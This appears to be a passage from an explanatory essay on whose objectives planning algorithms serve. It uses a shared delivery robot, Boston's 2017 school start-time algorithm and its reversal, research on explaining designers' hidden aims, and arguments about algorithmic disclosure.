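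Showing goal conflicts and adding constraints are methods that suit people who often make similar plans. In the warehouse study, people with the full display averaged 24 minutes and about five questions on a plan with only two robots and two pallets. That could be worthwhile for a warehouse manager, but few people would spend that long questioning a flight booking. Comparisons of effort between the methods are rough because only the path map study measured mental effort with an established questionnaire.

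For a language-model agent with a new user, a path map seems the best place to start, because people rarely think of the alternatives themselves. The map could show her, for example, that the agent had assumed she would pay for comfort, which she would be unlikely to ask about. Once she knows that an assumption matters, she can demand a different choice and see what she would give up.

But a map can't show every path. An agent that makes ten independent yes-or-no choices could have taken 1,024 paths, so someone has to decide which few the user will see. In the experiment, the researchers chose from analyses that experts had written. In ordinary use the agent would probably choose, and it might leave out an assumption it had not examined. For example, a teacher who saw nine paths that differed only in visit date and tour type would still have to pay the surcharge.

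## People affected by a plan who did not choose its objectives

Regret as defined so far measures a plan by the user's preferences, so a plan can have zero regret and still be bad for other people it affects. The delivery robot's user decides that avoiding a private room is worth 4 minutes, but the people who work in those rooms have no say in that number and gain nothing if her package arrives sooner. Similarly, a pedestrian has no say in a self-driving car's collision penalty.

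### One route for two people

Suppose two people share the delivery robot. Both count a collision as 10 minutes, but one counts a private room as half a minute and the other as 4 minutes. An engineer sets the robot's weight on private rooms to the average, 2.25 minutes.

| Route | Total for the first person (0.5) | Total for the second person (4) | Total with the average weight (2.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
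| A | 15.5 | 26 | 20.75 |
| B | 17 | 24 | 20.5 |
| C | 21 | 21 | 21 |

The first person wants A and the second wants C, but the robot takes B, which is neither's first choice.

B is still a defensible compromise. The first person's regret is 1.5 minutes and the second's is 3, for a total of 4.5, compared with 5 on route A and 5.5 on route C. Averaging the weights always selects the route with the lowest combined regret, provided a minute matters equally to both people. That is doubtful if one is sending blood samples and the other office post.

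The choice of unit also affects the result. If the engineer measures everything in private rooms instead of minutes, a minute is worth 2 rooms to the first person and a quarter of a room to the second. The average is 1.125 rooms, and with that weight the robot takes A. Their preferences haven't changed, but measuring in rooms gives more influence to the person who cares less about the rooms. Someone also has to decide whose weights to include. Ten people who work in the private rooms would easily outweigh one user if theirs counted.

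### Boston's school start times

Boston's public schools faced a much larger version of this problem in 2017. In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe the program they built to help the district choose a start time for each of its 125 schools.

The district staggers start times so that one bus can serve several schools each morning. Under a policy from 1990, schools started at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 and were supposed to swap times every five years, but the district never enforced this. By 2017, about 74% of high school students started before 8:00, which is bad for teenagers' sleep and health, and 33% of elementary school children finished after 4:00. High school students from poor families were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

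The district first surveyed parents and staff, who in autumn 2016 rated every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled each person's answers so that the favourite time scored 1 and the least favourite 0, then averaged them, counting parents twice as much as staff. Most people preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but the program calculated that each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. Opinions also differed so much within each school that any start time would have had both supporters and critics. The district decided that average preference was not a very meaningful objective.

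It turned instead to broader aims on which people were more likely to agree:

- as many high school students as possible starting after 8:00
- as few elementary school children as possible finishing after 4:00
- priority for schools with many special education students
- savings on buses to spend in classrooms

The district also wanted to achieve these aims equitably. The program minimised a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that reflected the district's priorities, and the researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) that the consultation reached about 10,000 people through 17 community meetings and other outreach. But the consultation didn't explain effectively how the changes would affect students' days, and families couldn't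 try the model.

On 6 December 2017, the School Committee unanimously approved the new policy. The proposed schedule would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary school children finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. It would also have freed as much as $18 million for classrooms. But 105 of the 125 schools would have had new start times, and WBUR (2017) reported that some elementary schools would have started as early as 7:15. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), start times at 17 elementary schools would have shifted by two hours or more.

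Many parents were furious when they saw the times for their own schools. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition, and about 200 opponents came to a committee meeting. Some parents with children at different schools faced up to three bus schedules. Others worried about paying for after-school care, which could cost more than $700 a month for two children. On 22 December, 16 days after the vote, Superintendent Tommy Chang dropped the new times for the coming year. Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* reprints his letter, in which he admits to "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district kept its new bus routes, which had taken 50 buses off the road and saved almost $5 million.

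### Wrong objectives or a fair trade-off

One reading of the protest is that the district gave the program the wrong objectives. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito describes co-signing a newspaper article that made this argument on the day the district gave up.

The stated aims support this reading, because none of them limited how much a school's hours could change. Bertsimas and colleagues list a penalty for changing a school's current time among the possibilities they explored with the district, so the program could have handled one. The aim for elementary schools was also crude, because a school that finished at 4:10 could meet it either by finishing at 3:55 or by starting at 7:15 and finishing at 1:55. The two changes were equally good on that objective alone, although the second left parents with two more hours of childcare to arrange.

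The other reading is that the trade-off was fair and the people who lost by it objected. Ito came to favour this view after the researchers got in touch and shared a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, compared with only about 15% of families in the city's public schools. Schools in whiter and wealthier areas had been more likely to have the start times parents liked best, so spreading those times more evenly meant taking some away from those schools. Families who stood to gain had less reason to protest.

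Two accounts agree that the plan treated racial groups alike, but disagree about whether it would have left them better or worse off. Goodman reports that about 54% of students in each main racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old times, 39% of white students, the best-placed group, started then. But a parents' group argued, in QUEST's *School committee members call for board to ‘revisit’ bell times*, that the district's own analysis showed every group losing these start times.

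Civil rights groups also opposed the plan, which is hard to explain as a defence of privilege. The Boston branch of the NAACP argued that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours, so a school day ending at 1:15 or 1:55 would be harder for them to manage. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, two of these groups welcomed the delay to the changes for elementary schools but supported later starts for high schools. They accepted one of the plan's main aims but objected to a hardship for parents that its stated objectives did not cover.

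That makes the first reading more convincing for elementary schools, even if the second explains who protested most loudly. It is less clear how much of the objection was to sudden change. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, said that no school's time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next. Such a limit would have given families time to adjust, but a 1:55 finish would still have meant extra childcare every year.

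The consultation couldn't have settled the matter, because it asked people about general aims before they could see how those aims would affect them. The traveller who set a minimum restaurant rating before seeing any prices had the same difficulty. Ito compares the protest to a study of self-driving cars, in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save many pedestrians but said they would never buy one. Since the program took only about half an hour to produce a schedule, the district could have shown families several complete schedules before the vote. Goodman thinks people might then have accepted less equity in exchange for more stability.

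Delarue and Martin later tried a more interactive approach in San Francisco. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes a faster program that let policymakers explore many schedules themselves. The district changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year on transport. This is encouraging, but the two cities differ in many ways. The policymakers also explored the options without the families, so the result doesn't show that families would accept a schedule more readily if they could explore the options themselves.

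### Explaining what the designer wanted

Unlike the parents in Boston, who at least knew who had set the objectives, users of a commercial planner may not know that anyone else's aims affect its plans. Suppose the delivery robot uses its user's own weights, with a private room worth 4 minutes, but the building manager has put boxes in the corridor on route C to keep robots away from the manager's office. The robot can truthfully explain that B is the better of the two remaining routes. An explanation based on rejected alternatives would never mention C, because the robot can't take it.

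Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025), in *Who Am I Dealing With?*, propose explanations that cover the designer's aims as well as the robot's actions. They assume that the designer has arranged the robot or its surroundings so that every optimal plan also achieves the designer's goal. The explanation then has three parts:

1. facts about the robot and its surroundings that make its plan the best one available
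2. any further facts needed to show that every optimal plan achieves the designer's goal
3. a change to something the designer controlled that would make a plan without that result optimal

For the delivery robot, the third part could be that C would be open if the manager moved the boxes. A program searches for the explanation that gives the user the fewest facts in total. On 20 standard planning problems, the search took between 8 and 76 seconds on average, while explaining only the robot's plan took less than half a second.

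Someone has to tell the program what the designer's goal might be and what the designer could have changed. Designers may prefer to hide this, so Caglar and colleagues expect the explanation would usually come from an independent tool. The method can only check a suspicion that someone already has about a designer.

In their user study, a robot recommended a path past advertisements in six scenarios, and 120 participants could accept it or choose another. Each advertisement delayed the robot by a few seconds. Participants received a fixed payment, so the researchers assumed that they would want to finish quickly. The researchers divided the participants into three equal groups. One saw no explanations, one saw explanations of the robot's choice, and one saw explanations of both the robot's choice and the designer's aims.

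In the scenarios with two paths, people who saw only the robot's explanation chose the path without advertisements 55.8% of the time. Those who also learned that the designer wanted the robot to pass the advertisements chose it 18.3% of the time. In the scenarios with a third path, which the robot couldn't complete, the figures were 35% and 9.2%. People who learned the designer's aims also trusted the designer more.

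These results don't mean that people approved of being steered. Some participants seem to have taken the designer's goal as an instruction, and one wrote that avoiding the advertisements might mean "failing the brief". Another wasn't sure whether the task was to avoid or see them. The designers were also the researchers paying the participants, and a few seconds' delay mattered very little. Caglar and colleagues suggest rewarding speed in future studies. It would also help to make the designer an outside company whose gain is plainly the participant's loss.

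Until someone runs such a study, an explanation of this kind should probably say how the designer's aim disadvantages the user. On its own, "The manager closed this corridor" could sound like a rule to respect, but a user who also learns that the closure sends the robot through two private rooms has a reason to complain.

### Learning the weights of different groups

A planner that serves many people could learn their different weights instead of averaging them. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) separate what a value means from how much it matters in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that people nearly agree on what a value means, such as which of two trips is more intrusive, but differ in how much weight they give that value.

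Each person compares pairs of trips, both overall and on each value separately. From these answers, the program learns one reward function for each value, shared by everyone. It also sorts people into groups, with a set of weights and a policy for each. Two measures show how well the groups fit:

representativeness = 1 − the average share of pairs that a person ranks differently from their group

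conciseness = the smallest share of pairs that any two groups rank differently

High representativeness means the groups describe their members well, and high conciseness means no two groups are nearly the same. The two people who share the delivery robot disagree about every pair of routes. If the program puts them in one group, the group's ranking of each pair can match only one of them, so representativeness can't exceed 0.5. If each person has a separate group, both measures are 1.

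Separate policies work well if the robot makes separate trips, because it can take route A for the first person and route C for the second. But a school can't start at 7:15 for some families and 8:30 for others, and the people in the private rooms have to put up with whichever route the user's group prefers. In these cases, grouping people by preference shows where they disagree but doesn't settle it. The groups are still more useful than an average, because a district that saw two distinct groups within a school would know that a compromise might suit neither.

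The Boston case also casts doubt on the assumption that people mean the same thing by a value. The district and the NAACP both wanted equity, but the district's analysis compared the start times different groups would get, while the NAACP also considered how easily families could adapt to them. A program that learned a single meaning of equity from both would misrepresent at least one of them.

The program can also learn only from people who answer. In Boston, survey response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students. The researchers partly compensated by adding three imaginary parents to every school, each with the average preferences of all parents in the survey. This stopped a few answers from deciding a school's score, but it couldn't show what the parents who hadn't responded wanted. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues evaluated their method in two artificial environments,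 where this problem doesn't arise.

### Duties to disclose the trade-off

People who can't choose a planner's objectives might at least have a right to know what they are. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that organisations using algorithms to make important decisions act, to varying degrees, as agents of the public. Because these organisations may have aims of their own, which secrecy makes easier to pursue, they shouldn't be the ones who decide what to disclose.

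Organisations usually object that people would game the system. New York City, for example, doesn't tell parents how its school admissions algorithm works, partly for this reason. Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosure causes serious gaming only under four conditions:

- the system relies on an imperfect measure of what it is meant to assess
- the disclosure concerns something people can change about themselves
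- changing it is cheap enough to be worthwhile
- the change improves their result without making them more deserving of it

The choice of objectives fails the second condition because only the designer controls it. A parent who knows how heavily a district weighs late finishes can use that knowledge to change her child's start time only by arguing for a different weight.

The objection is stronger when a system uses people's stated preferences. Suppose a Boston parent likes 8:30 best and 8:00 almost as much. If she honestly rates them 7 and 6, and the worst time 1, 8:00 scores 0.83 after rescaling. If she knows how the scoring works, she can also rate 8:00 at 1, which lowers its score to zero and helps 8:30. A district could avoid this by publishing its objectives and weights but not the details of its survey scoring, although parents would then have to trust the scoring.

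Trade secrecy is the other common objection. A company that has to reveal its methods may lose business to competitors who copy them, and might then invest less in new ones. Cofone and Strandburg find this unconvincing when a public body designs its own system or pays for a custom one, because the developer has already been paid. The objection is stronger for products that a company sells to many customers. Even then, the company could tell the people affected how it trades cost against safety without publishing its code, and show more to an auditor. Cofone and Strandburg recommend tailoring disclosure to the audience in this way.

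They also propose that an organisation should have to disclose more if its system makes many more errors for one social group than another, or if its results differ greatly between groups, unless it can justify not doing so. This rule suits decisions with right and wrong answers, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It would work less well for a trade-off like Boston's. By the district's figures, the plan treated racial groups alike, so comparing their start times would not have triggered further disclosure.

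Families in Boston lacked a clear account of what the School Committee's aims would mean for their own school and how changing the result would affect others. Secrecy wasn't the main problem, since the committee had adopted the aims in public and the researchers had put their bus-routing software online. Goodman suggests that public bodies should require such an account when they commission an algorithm, including a tool that shows how a change for one neighbourhood would affect everyone else.

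Such a tool might also make people angrier. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) suggests that the algorithm worsened the conflict by making the choices stark. Ito expects that most people would have accepted the plan if they had understood its aims, but doubts that privileged families would have given up good start times voluntarily. A district that fears a backlash therefore has a reason to keep the trade-off vague, but in Boston keeping it vague only delayed the argument until after the vote.
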